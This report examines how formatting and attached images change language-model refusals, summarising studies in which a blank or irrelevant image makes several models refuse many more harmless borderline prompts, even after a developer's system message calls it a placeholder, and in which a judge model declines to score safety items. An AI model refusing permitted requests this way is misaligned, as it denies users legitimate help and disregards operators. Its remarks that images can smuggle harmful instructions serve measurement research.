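# How fonts, images and text formatting change what language models refuse

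## How formatting reaches a language model, and how refusals are measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. Whether a model refuses should depend on what the user asks, but every request also has a presentation, meaning everything about the input that can change while the request stays the same, such as the font, the markup, the characters that spell the words, and whether the words are typed or sent as a picture. This report examines whether a model can answer a request in one presentation and refuse it in another.

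Some kinds of presentation change what models refuse. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uncontrolled Variable* that several models refuse far more harmless questions when a blank image comes with them. The effect of fonts is less clear, because the font on a user's screen normally doesn't reach the model.

### How monospace gets in

A monospaced typeface, such as Courier, gives every character the same width. When someone types a question into a chat window that displays Courier, the model receives the characters but not the font, so changing the display to Times doesn't change the input. If a model does react to "monospace", the cause must be something other than the display font, such as code markup, a set of special Unicode letters, or the pixels of a screenshot or scan.

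The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is a harmless one about stopping a computer program, but it contains an alarming verb. When it is typed as plain text, software called a tokenizer turns it into tokens, the units a model processes. *Byte BPE Tokenization as an Inverse string Homomorphism* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the tokenizer converts the text into bytes under a scheme such as UTF-8, then groups the bytes into chunks, each with an ID number. In the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the letter "a" is token 64 and "aaaa" is the single token 24794. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) explains that before any grouping, a pattern cuts the text into word-like pieces, and no token may cross a cut. Most byte-level tokenizers still use GPT-2's pattern, which cuts the example into eight pieces, the seven words and the question mark. All eight are common,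 so the model probably receives eight tokens.

Suppose the writer puts backticks around the sentence, the usual way to mark code in a chat window. The window displays the sentence in a monospaced font, but the model receives the backticks themselves. Under GPT-2's pattern, the seven words stay exactly as before, the opening backtick forms its own piece, and the closing one joins the question mark, which adds one or two tokens in total. An HTML code tag adds about six, because its brackets and the word "code" also need tokens. Either way, the model receives the same words plus a hint that they are code.

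The special letters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. It includes styled alphabets for mathematicians, one of which looks monospaced. In that alphabet, the example becomes 𝙷𝚘𝚠 𝚍𝚘 𝙸 𝚔𝚒𝚕𝚕 𝚊 𝙿𝚢𝚝𝚑𝚘𝚗 𝚙𝚛𝚘𝚌𝚎𝚜𝚜? A human reader hardly notices the change, but the new string shares only the spaces and the question mark with the original. An ordinary "a" is character number 97 and takes one byte in UTF-8, while the monospaced "𝚊" is number 120,458 and takes four. The 24 letters of the sentence therefore fill 96 bytes, and the whole string grows from 31 bytes to 103.

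The number of tokens this produces depends on what the tokenizer learned to group. According to *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), production tokenizers, including OpenAI's o200k_base and the one in Meta's Llama 3, start from bytes, and a character that was too rare in the tokenizer's training text takes one token per byte. Its example is a Devanagari letter that takes three bytes and therefore three tokens. A character takes at most four tokens, according to *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025). The example sentence could thus take up to 103 tokens, none of them the ordinary token for "kill". The actual count will often be lower, because the styled letters share their first bytes and a tokenizer may have learned to merge those.

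Some tokenizers first apply compatibility folding, which replaces styled letters with their plain equivalents, so the model receives the original eight tokens. Others, including those that *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) compares, skip this step and leave the input unchanged. The same styled string may therefore reach one model as ordinary text and another as unusual input.

A typeface itself can reach a model only as pixels. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, cuts a picture into patches and turns the patches into tokens. Zhang and colleagues report that one such model, Qwen3-VL 8B, uses 64, 256 and 2,304 tokens for square images of 256, 512 and 1,536 pixels a side. That works out to one token for every square of 32 by 32 pixels. At that rate, a strip 512 pixels wide and 64 high would take 32 tokens whether it was blank or showed the example sentence in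 Courier or Times. The letter shapes affect only what the tokens contain.

The software that serves a model may resize an image before cutting it up. Each host sets its own resizing limits, so the same screenshot can reach the same model at different resolutions through different providers. Some products first run text-recognition software on an image and pass only the characters to the model, so the typeface is again lost.

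Someone who complains that "monospace triggers refusals" could therefore mean two extra punctuation marks, a hundred unfamiliar tokens, or a picture. An experiment on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

### Refusal, over-refusal and calibration

Here, a refusal is a response that declines the task on grounds of safety or policy, so a reply that a scan is too blurry to read counts as a failure but not a refusal. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled responses to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, and full refusals from answers that open with a disclaimer and then attempt the task. Users seem to dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones. In nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, ordinary answers won 36% of the time, technical refusals 16%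 and ethical refusals 8%.

An over-refusal is a refusal of a harmless request that the model should have answered. Over-refusals tend to occur on borderline-benign prompts, which are harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects or use alarming words, such as the question about killing a process.

The refusal rate is the share of a stated set of prompts that a model refuses. It is a poor measure of quality on its own. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses only harmful requests would both score 100% on a set of harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the first would still score 100% and the second would score zero. Refusal calibration is how well refusals track the harm in requests, and measuring it requires both harmful and harmless prompts.

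Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, show that this happens with real models. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts on protein design. The task stays fixed within a set and only the target protein changes: a human protein with no security flags, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from the most tightly regulated organisms and toxins (the "dual-use" tier). They ran 19 models in May 2026, five times per prompt. Separately, they wrote 15 prompts so plainly harmful that any well-aligned model ought to refuse them. Seven models refused all 15 on every run, and those seven behaved very differently on the harmless prompts. Five of them:

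| Model | Plainly harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 100% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 100% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 100% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 100% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

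Youden's J, in the last column, is the refusal rate on prompts a model should refuse minus the refusal rate on prompts it should answer. It is 1 for a model that separates the two perfectly and 0 for one that refuses everything, nothing, or at random. Any measure of calibration depends on someone's judgment of which prompts belong in each group. Here the dual-use prompts are counted as ones the model should refuse, which is disputable because they keep a legitimate research setting and some biologists would want answers to them.

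The same arithmetic applies to formats. Suppose that moving a request into a picture raises a model's refusals of harmful prompts from 80% to 90%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 30%. J falls from 0.70 to 0.60, so the model has become more cautious but worse at telling the two kinds of request apart. A test that used only harmful prompts would make the picture format look safer.

### Three events that look like a refusal

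To a user, a declined request is a declined request. To a developer who calls a model through its programming interface (API), it can be one of three quite separate events. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of the documentation for the Claude models, lists them:

- The model itself writes the refusal, and it arrives as ordinary text.
- A safety classifier, a separate model that screens the exchange, stops the response midway. The interface then labels the result with the stop reason "refusal" and may add a policy category such as "cyber".
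- The interface rejects the input before the model answers, because it fails a validation check, and returns an error with code 400.

A developer who watches only error rates will miss the classifier stop, because it comes back as a successful request (code 200). Later messages in the conversation will also be refused unless the developer removes or rewrites the turn that triggered the stop. A rejected input, by contrast, may have nothing to do with safety. An image file that fails a technical check has not been refused in the sense above, and a study that counts it as a refusal will overstate how often models refuse images.

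Studies of formatting can misattribute refusals because a change of format may affect the model, the classifier or the validation step. Weidener and colleagues found that 2,218 of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason label, a reference to safety policy. They concluded that their figures describe the full service through which customers use Claude, including its filters, rather than the model's own weights. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running openly downloadable models on their own machines without a filter.

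### Comparing two formats prompt by prompt

The cleanest way to test a format is a paired comparison: put the same prompts to the same model in both presentations, and count the prompts whose outcome changes. An invented example shows how it works. A researcher has 100 harmless prompts. The model refuses 12 of them in format A and 20 in format B. Behind those totals lies this table:

| | Answered in B | Refused in B |
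|---|---|---|
| **Answered in A** | 78 | 10 |
| **Refused in A** | 2 | 10 |

Ten prompts flipped towards refusal and two flipped away from it. The other 88 came out the same both times, so they carry no information about which format draws more refusals, and the exact McNemar test leaves them out. The test supposes that the format makes no difference. Each of the 12 flips is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and 12 tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely results. One of those results has no flips away from refusal, 12 have exactly one, and 66 have exactly two. Doubling the sum, to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction, gives

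p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4096 = 0.039.

If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 100. Researchers commonly treat a probability below 5 in 100 (0.05) as evidence of a real effect, so this result narrowly meets that threshold.

Pairing each prompt's two results affects the p-value. A standard test that treated the totals, 12 and 20 refusals out of 100, as coming from two unrelated groups would give a p of about 0.12. The totals also don't show how many prompts flipped in each direction. If 18 prompts had flipped towards refusal and 10 away from it, the rates would still be 12% and 20%, but the McNemar p would be 0.18.

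Such a p-value does not measure the size of the effect. It becomes weaker evidence as a researcher tries more formats. If ten formats have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 can be as high as 40%. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but repeated runs of one prompt are not. When Weidener and colleagues used an approximate version of the test to compare Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.7, they counted 112 runs that moved to refusal and one that moved away. That count treats five runs of the same prompt as if they were independent. Their count by prompt is safer and just as clear, with 23 prompts moving to refusal and none moving back.

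### Why the same prompt can get two outcomes

Some switches between refusing and complying happen with no change of format. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest score, so identical input should give identical output, but in practice it often doesn't.

Part of the reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 when added from the left and 0.6 when added from the right. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which follows an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that rounding is only part of the answer, because the computation for a fixed batch of requests can come out the same every time. But a server groups requests from many users into batches, and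 a batch of a different size may add its numbers in a different order. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the lab's conclusion that the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes the batch size. A borderline answer can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service.

Caching is another source of variation. A server may store its computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it. The next pass then processes fewer tokens at once, which can change the arithmetic. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this with requests sent one at a time, so that batching could not affect the results. It cites an earlier measurement in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

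These numerical differences are tiny and usually change nothing a user would see. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but considerably affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. When a model is about equally likely to open with an apology or an answer, both openings fall in that middle range. The paper did not test refusals, but its finding suggests that borderline prompts are the most likely to be refused on some runs and answered on others.

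A model's response to the same harmful prompt can change between runs, even at temperature 0. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times each at temperature 0, and labeled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 4.9% of prompts on the most consistent model and 12.0% on the least consistent. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%. These figures somewhat overstate how much this variation would affect a comparison of two formats, because five runs give the label more chances to change than two and because many changes were between refusal and partial help. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run at temperature 0 matched the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time. Larsen did not test large commercial models or harmless prompts.

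In a paired comparison, random variation changes some results in each direction, which mostly makes a real effect harder to see. Drift is more dangerous because if a researcher runs format A on Monday and format B on Thursday, a change the provider makes on Wednesday will look like an effect of the format. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected both sides of every comparison in one job. One model's refusal rate on the same typed prompts at temperature 0 did vary across three separate jobs, at 51%, 54% and 53%. As a further check, they shuffled both versions of every prompt into a single batch, and on three models the measured difference changed by no more than four points.

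### When the judge is wrong

When a study collects thousands of responses, another language model usually decides whether each one is a refusal. The older method is to check responses against a list of phrases such as "I can't help with". *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) argues that such lists fail on soft refusals, partial help and answers that begin with a safety warning. They do better when refusals are blunt. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase list with a panel of three judge models on 150 responses and found 97.3% agreement. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the list had missed.

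Judge models also make mistakes, and their instructions matter a lot. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a judge that was right on 98% of 120 test responses but agreed poorly with human labels when identifying over-refusals, with a kappa of 0.48. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge had counted vague suggestions and partial answers as compliance. A judge with stricter instructions reached 0.81, and WildGuard, a widely used classifier, reached 0.60.

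A judge can also label identical responses differently. Larsen looked at prompts for which a model had produced five byte-identical responses. The judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B and 1 of 643 on Llama 3.1 8B. At least 9 of the 81 flips recorded for Qwen at temperature 0 therefore came from the judge, not the model. Two judges from different companies agreed on 89.1% of responses. Their most common disagreement was over whether a response was a refusal or partial help.

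Pairing removes some of this error. If a judge is too strict by the same amount in both formats, both refusal rates rise but the difference between them does not change. Pairing does not help if the format changes the style of the answers, for example by adding caveats, and the judge mistakes the caveats for refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested for this with 100 responses that people had labelled without seeing the judge's verdict. The judge overcounted refusals by 4.1 points for text and by 7.8 points when an image was present. The gap is about 3.8 points, but with only some 50 responses on each side, its 95% interval runs from −8.3 to +15.9. Even an error at the top of that interval could not explain a shift of 30 or 50 points, though it could explain much of a shift of 20. This bound is approximate because the labelled responses came from a related experiment in which the images carried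 content.

The model used to judge answers sometimes refuses too. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) used Claude to score a Brazilian-Portuguese model's answers, and Claude declined to score two of the six safety items, whatever the answer was. The software averaged the other four, and the original report did not indicate that two were missing.

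## Experiments that attach an image and leave the request unchanged

Most tests of over-refusal in vision-language models change what the picture shows. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025), for example, tests harmless instructions paired with harmful pictures, so a model that refuses may be reacting to what the picture shows. To test whether the mere presence of an image matters, researchers need an image whose content gives the model no reason to refuse.

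Zhang and colleagues sent every prompt to a model twice, once as typed text alone and once with an image of a plain white rectangle attached. The image file was identical for every prompt, so it carried no information about any of them.

### A white rectangle and three sets of harmless prompts

The study covers four commercial models (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and seven open models, which the researchers ran themselves. They collected the responses at temperature 0, nearly all of them between 6 and 9 August 2026 and the rest on 21 August.

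The harmless prompts came from three public collections, 100 from each. AlpacaEval supplied ordinary instructions, OR-Bench (a benchmark built to measure over-refusal) supplied borderline-benign prompts, and JailbreakBench supplied harmless questions on the same topics as its harmful ones. GPT-5 mini judged which responses were refusals. Empty responses counted as refusals, so some refusals recorded for the commercial models could have come from a provider's filter.

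The share of prompts that each model refused, first as text and then with the white image, was:

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Borderline-benign prompts (OR-Bench) | Topic-matched prompts (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

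On the borderline prompts, the change is statistically significant for each of the first three models (exact McNemar test, p ≤ 0.0000015) but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift in a threshold. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request looks risky enough to pass some bar. Lowering the bar makes no difference to a request for a pasta recipe, which is nowhere near it, but catches many requests that were just underneath. The description fits Claude and GPT-4o mini very well. It fits Flash-Lite less well, because that model also began to refuse ordinary instructions. (The paper marks this rise, too, with a p-value below 0.0000015. That can't be right, since a net change of 13 prompts cannot give a value below about 0.0002, but the rise is significant either way.)

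In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently tested ten open models by attaching a white square to everyday instructions, and also found mostly small changes in refusal rates. The rates moved by about three percentage points or less on eight of the models, but rose from 2.0% to 5.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 6.1% to 15.3% on the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B. They didn't include borderline prompts, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the large shifts in the middle column above.

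### The result by topic

The OR-Bench file groups its prompts by topic, and the first 100 cover only deception and harassment. Zhang and colleagues noticed this after their first run and repeated the test with 30 prompts from each of the benchmark's ten topics. They left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no effect in the first run. The table gives the percentage-point rise in refusals when the white image is attached.

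| Topic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | +80 | +43 | +13 |
| Harassment | +53 | +23 | +27 |
| Harmful advice | +47 | +53 | +20 |
| Hate | +57 | +33 | +53 |
| Illegal activity | +53 | +33 | +43 |
| Privacy | +50 | +43 | +40 |
| Self-harm | +63 | +27 | +37 |
| Sexual content | +40 | +27 | +57 |
| Unethical conduct | +20 | +43 | +20 |
| Violence | +60 | +37 | +37 |
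| All 300 prompts | +52 | +36 | +35 |

Refusal increased in all 30 comparisons, and 26 of the increases remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all topics, 158 prompts moved towards refusal on Claude and one moved away. The first sample covered a narrow range of topics, but if anything it understated the shift.

The differences between topics are less certain because each figure is based on only 30 prompts, so a single prompt changes it by more than three percentage points. Still, some of the gaps are too large to be explained by the small sample. Claude refused 2 of the 30 deception prompts as text and 26 with the white image, while Flash-Lite refused only four more with the image than without it. All three models would refuse many more harmless questions about self-harm or privacy if the image were attached.

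### Drawings, captions and colours

A model might refuse more often with a blank image because it is an odd thing to attach, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the borderline test with a clip-art rabbit, which has no text and is unrelated to the questions. Claude refused 10% of the prompts as text, 64% with a white image and 58% with the rabbit. GPT-4o mini refused 13%, 43% and 44% in the same three conditions. Both models refused far more often with the rabbit than with text alone, so the blankness of the white image doesn't explain the increase.

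Flash-Lite refused 63% of the time with the rabbit and 34% with the white image. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 15% to 25% with the rabbit. This rise was statistically significant, but the slightly smaller rise in a repeat was not.

The content of an irrelevant image can thus change the size of the shift. To test this more carefully, the researchers compared a blank image with one of the same size that showed a typed caption about a mountain landscape. With the caption, Flash-Lite refused 30 more prompts per 100 and Claude 28 more, but GPT-4o mini refused only one more. They then made three different drawings and three different captions, in case the result depended on one unusual file. On Claude and Flash-Lite, all the drawings and captions raised refusals above the level for a blank image, by 23 to 25 points on average. On GPT-4o mini, the captions made almost no difference,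 and the drawings lowered refusals slightly.

The strangest result was that Flash-Lite's refusal rate depended on the colour of an attached empty square, which has no bearing on whether a question should be answered. The model refused 34% of the borderline prompts with a white square, 47% with a grey one and 56% with a black one. Changing the square from white to black turned 22 answers into refusals and no refusals into answers.

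The colour result comes from this one model, though. GPT-4o mini refused at almost the same rate whatever the colour, and its rate stayed within an eight-point band across every size, shape, colour and drawing tested. None of the images affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers didn't test colour on Claude, the most strongly affected of the four models, because each run cost about twenty times as much. Claude's refusals rose by 54 points with a white image of 1,024 by 768 pixels and by 38 with one of 512 by 512, but those figures come from separate runs, so they are only weak evidence that size matters for Claude.

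### Open models

The seven open models ran without a provider's filter and gave these results on the borderline prompts:

| Model | Refused as text | Refused with a white image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% | 13% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 72% | 80% |
| InternVL3-8B | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37% | 37% |
| Pixtral 12B | 4% | 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10% | 2% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, shifted about as much as GPT-4o mini. None of its responses were empty. Replies that opened with a careful explanation without the image became flat refusals with it. The other six changes are too small to distinguish from chance after correcting for the number of tests.

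Zhang and colleagues chose Qwen3-VL-8B because it had the largest shift of the five open models they scanned. The rise was similar in three separate runs, at 32, 28 and 29 points, whereas results selected this way are often partly luck and shrink when measured again. The model's refusals of ordinary instructions rose only from 2% to 5%, so the pattern matches that of Claude and GPT-4o mini.

The shift doesn't require a provider's filter, since the open model Qwen3-VL-8B shows it without one. Accepting images isn't enough to cause it, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the previous generation of the same open family, also accepts them and doesn't show the shift. The two models differ in their safety training, the part that processes images, and their data. Any of these could explain the different results, and the experiment can't separate them.

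### Length, wording and hosting

Attaching an image adds tokens to the input, changes how the software arranges the request, and sends data through the model's image encoder, which turns patches of the image into tokens. Nobody outside the company can test these changes separately on a commercial model, but Zhang and colleagues could rule out some of them as explanations for changes in refusals on Qwen3-VL-8B.

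They first varied the size of the image. Refusals on this model rise steadily as the white square grows, from 23 points above the text rate at 256 pixels a side to 36 points above it at 1,536. They also rise with the size of grey and black squares, and at any one size the colour changes the rate by only three to seven points. A bigger image also becomes more tokens, so the model might be refusing more because its input is longer.

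As a check, the researchers padded the typed prompts with a filler sentence to add as many tokens as each image would. The model refused 54% of the prompts when they had neither padding nor an image.

| Extra tokens | Refused with text padding | Refused with a white image |
|---|---|---|
| about 64 | 47% | 73% |
| about 260 | 50% | 76% |
| about 2,310 | 54% | 86% |

The longest padding repeats the filler sentence 110 times and has no effect on the refusal rate, so length doesn't explain the shift. Every row in the right-hand column has one image in the same place, so the arrangement of the request can't explain the upward trend there. The arrangement could still explain part of the jump from no image to a small image.

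Another possible explanation is that the model reacts to the mention of an image. To test this, the researchers wrote a system message (instructions a developer places before a conversation) that mentioned an image in words that were true whether or not one was attached. They ran all four combinations of image and mention on Qwen3-VL-8B, which refused 51% of the prompts with neither, 59% with only the mention, 81% with only the image and 79% with both. When the mention was present, adding the image moved 20 prompts to refusal and none away from it. The mention alone may have a small effect, since 12 prompts moved towards refusal and 4 away, but the test was too small to tell.

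The last check was whether the hosting system affected the results. Gemma 3 12B is available both as a download and through Amazon's cloud service, so the same weights can run on two systems. Adding a white image raised its refusals by 7 percentage points on both, from 6% to 13% on Amazon's and from 5% to 12% on the researchers' own. This is good evidence that Amazon's software didn't cause the shift in this model. It is weaker evidence about the other models, because Gemma's shift is so small that there was little for the host to alter. Testing Qwen3-VL-8B on two hosts would have been more informative, but Amazon's service offers only a far larger version of that model.

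### Telling a model to ignore the image

To prevent refusals that an irrelevant image might cause, Zhang and colleagues wrote a system message for the model. It describes the image as a fixed placeholder with no bearing on the request and instructs the model to respond as if no image were attached.

Explicitly telling the models to disregard the image reduced refusals a little. Claude's refusal rate fell from 64% to 52%, GPT-4o mini's from 43% to 36% and Flash-Lite's from 34% to 28%, though Flash-Lite's drop could be due to chance. All three rates were still far above the 10% to 13% that the models refused as plain text, and roughly three quarters of the increase over plain text remained.

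The instruction backfired on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused 14% of the prompts with the white image alone and 15% without it, but 47% with both the image and the instruction.

To find out why, the researchers removed the image and added the instruction in stages. With no system message, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the prompts. Adding only an instruction to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%. Adding a sentence that described any attached file as a meaningless placeholder raised it to 40%. When "image" replaced "file" in that sentence, the rate was 39%. Mentioning an attachment therefore increased refusals even though nothing was attached, and calling it an image instead of a file made almost no difference.

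These results suggest that small additions to the system message can raise refusals on this model, and that mentioning attachments raises them further. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as a reaction to a claim that an attachment exists, which is a bit too strong. The phrase "any file attached" leaves open whether there is a file, and 10 of the 25 points came from a message that didn't mention files.

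The same finding makes the results for the other three models harder to interpret. If a harmless system message also makes Claude or GPT-4o mini more cautious, the instruction to ignore the image may remove more of the image's influence than it appears to, while also causing some refusals itself. The researchers ran the step-by-step version only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it isn't possible to tell whether this happens with the other models.

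### Harmful requests

A model that has become more cautious should also do better on requests it ought to refuse. Zhang and colleagues checked this with OR-Bench's harmful prompts, which were built the same way as its borderline ones. A judge counted how many of 100 harmful requests got a harmful answer, so a lower count is better.

The last column of the table combines the results for the two kinds of prompt into an approximate Youden's J. The calculation counts every harmful request that got no harmful answer as a refusal, which won't always be accurate.

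| Model | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Borderline-benign prompts refused | Approximate J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 12% → 63% | 0.70 → 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6% → 1% | 12% → 46% | 0.82 → 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 5% | 11% → 34% | 0.78 → 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% → 13% | 16% → 13% | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% → 1% | 53% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.17 |

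The white image prevented all 18 harmful answers on Claude. It also reduced harmful answers on Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, but the first reduction is barely statistically significant and the second falls just short. Wherever refusals of harmless prompts rose sharply, J fell, so calibration got worse. Whether the image is still worth using depends on how rare harmful requests are and how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal.

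Qwen3-VL-8B gave almost no harmful answers even without the image, but attaching it still raised refusals of harmless prompts by 29 points. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the image lowered harmful answers from 17% to 7%. In the ten cases that changed, the model had originally opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content, but with the image attached it refused without supplying it. When the researchers disguised the same requests as computer code, the image seemed to raise harmful answers from 63% to 73%, although the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

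Two other open models clearly shifted the other way on harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 48% to 81% on Pixtral 12B and from 37% to 76% on LLaVA-1.5-7B. This fits what Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) had reported about older open models in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*.

### Could an attachment be a fair warning sign?

It may be reasonable for models to refuse more borderline requests when an image is attached. People use images to get around safety training, so a request with an image might be more dangerous, on average, than the same request without one. If a model learned this pattern in training, it would make sense for it to refuse more often when an image is present, because the user would be more likely to intend harm.

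A hypothetical example shows why this defence is plausible. Suppose a model should refuse when the chance of harmful intent is above 30%, and images are twice as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. A borderline request with a 20% chance of harmful intent has odds of 1 to 4. Attaching an image doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%, so the model should refuse. An ordinary request with a 1% chance rises only to about 2%, so the model should still answer. A sensible policy would therefore produce a large shift in refusals on borderline prompts and none on ordinary ones, as happened with Claude and GPT-4o mini.

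Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't measure how often attachments accompany harmful requests in real traffic. But they argue that a policy based on whether an image is attached shouldn't depend on which meaningless image it is. If a model refuses more often with a black square than with a white one, it isn't following such a policy.

This argument is good against Flash-Lite but much weaker against the other models. Attaching an image raises GPT-4o mini's refusal rate by about 30 points, and the rate is nearly the same for every image the researchers tried, as it would be for a model with a consistent policy about attachments. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate hardly changes with the image's colour, although it does change with its size. The effect of an empty image's colour has not been tested on Claude.

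The reply also assumes that an image's colour, size and content are unrelated to risk. They couldn't indicate which questions were risky, because the image was the same for every prompt. But the defence was about patterns in real traffic, and the researchers have no more data on how image size relates to risk than on how attachment does. Typed words in images are a known way to smuggle in harmful instructions, so extra caution about a caption could be part of the same reasonable policy. A similar explanation for black squares is hard to find, though perhaps not impossible.

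Flash-Lite's refusals rose by 23 points with a white square and by 45 with a black one. The difference between the two colors doesn't show that the whole shift is unjustified, because the first 23 points could be reasonable caution and the other 22 could be noise from a badly tuned model. That noise would be a flaw, but a smaller one than reacting to something irrelevant.

As further evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that the shift goes in opposite directions on different models. This shows that the makers didn't all arrive at one sensible policy, but it is weak evidence against any single model, and the two clear reversals are on models with weak safety training. They also cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's reaction to a file that wasn't there, which is a fair point, but only about that model.

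The instruction to ignore the image is stronger evidence, particularly for Claude. In the system message, the developer stated that the image was a placeholder. A model weighing evidence about risk and trusting the developer should have gone most of the way back to its text-only behaviour. Claude's rate fell only from 64% to 52%, compared with 10% for plain text. The message seems too bland to have raised suspicion itself, although people who want to misuse a model do write instructions to disregard an attachment.

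Claude and Flash-Lite are probably reacting to something cruder than risk, though this is less certain for GPT-4o mini. The companies could settle much of the question by checking their own records, which outsiders can't see, to compare how often requests with and without images are harmful.

### Limits of the study

Zhang and colleagues used one fixed image for all the prompts in each condition. This makes the comparison clean, but they didn't test the photographs, screenshots and scans that users attach. Li and colleagues paired everyday photographs at random with neutral instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 17.7% of these, compared with 5.3% with a white square and 2.0% with no image. Gemma 4 31B refused 19.2% with a photograph, 4.9% with a white square and 1.8% with no image. Real pictures might therefore cause larger shifts than blank ones, although a judge may have mistaken some complaints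 that the photograph didn't match the instruction for refusals.

The refusal counts depend on model judges. When Zhang and colleagues re-scored the 300-prompt sample with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it counted more refusals in both conditions, but the shifts changed by at most 5 points. They went from 52 to 57 points on Claude and from 36 to 34 on GPT-4o mini, and stayed at 35 on Flash-Lite. Their check against human labels leaves shifts of around 20 points less certain than the largest ones.

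The researchers ran 69 significance tests and sorted them into nine groups to correct for multiple testing. They chose the groups after they had the data, which gave them some freedom to pick groups that favored their results. This doesn't matter much here, because the shifts on Claude, GPT-4o mini, Flash-Lite and Qwen3-VL-8B remain significant under the strictest correction, which treats all 69 tests as one group. The difference between black and white squares on Flash-Lite does too.

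The age of the models matters more, because none of the four commercial models was its maker's newest when the study ran, and GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. The problem might be gone in newer models, or it might be worse. The effect can differ greatly from one release to the next. In the same run and on the same prompts, a white image changed the refusal rate by one point on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 28 points on its successor.

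## Experiments that show the same words as pixels, in different fonts and sizes

In the blank-image experiments, the request was always typed. A photograph or screenshot of the request, unlike typed text, shows the model the typeface. If a monospaced font can change what a model refuses, the change should appear in experiments that use such images.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether changing the font or size of a request shown as an image changes how often models refuse it. Researchers have separately measured how fonts affect the accuracy of answers and how often models refuse to describe alarming words in a picture.

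### The test that monospaced type needs

Screenshots of code usually show monospaced text, so a model might recognise "How do I kill a Python process?" as a programming question more easily in Courier than in Times, and refuse it less often. This is a guess, and the typeface may well make no difference.

To test whether the font affects refusals, a researcher could take a set of borderline-benign prompts, turn each one into rendered text (words drawn as pixels in an image) in several fonts, and count the prompts whose outcome changes with the font. Isolating the font's effect is difficult because changing the font usually changes other things too.

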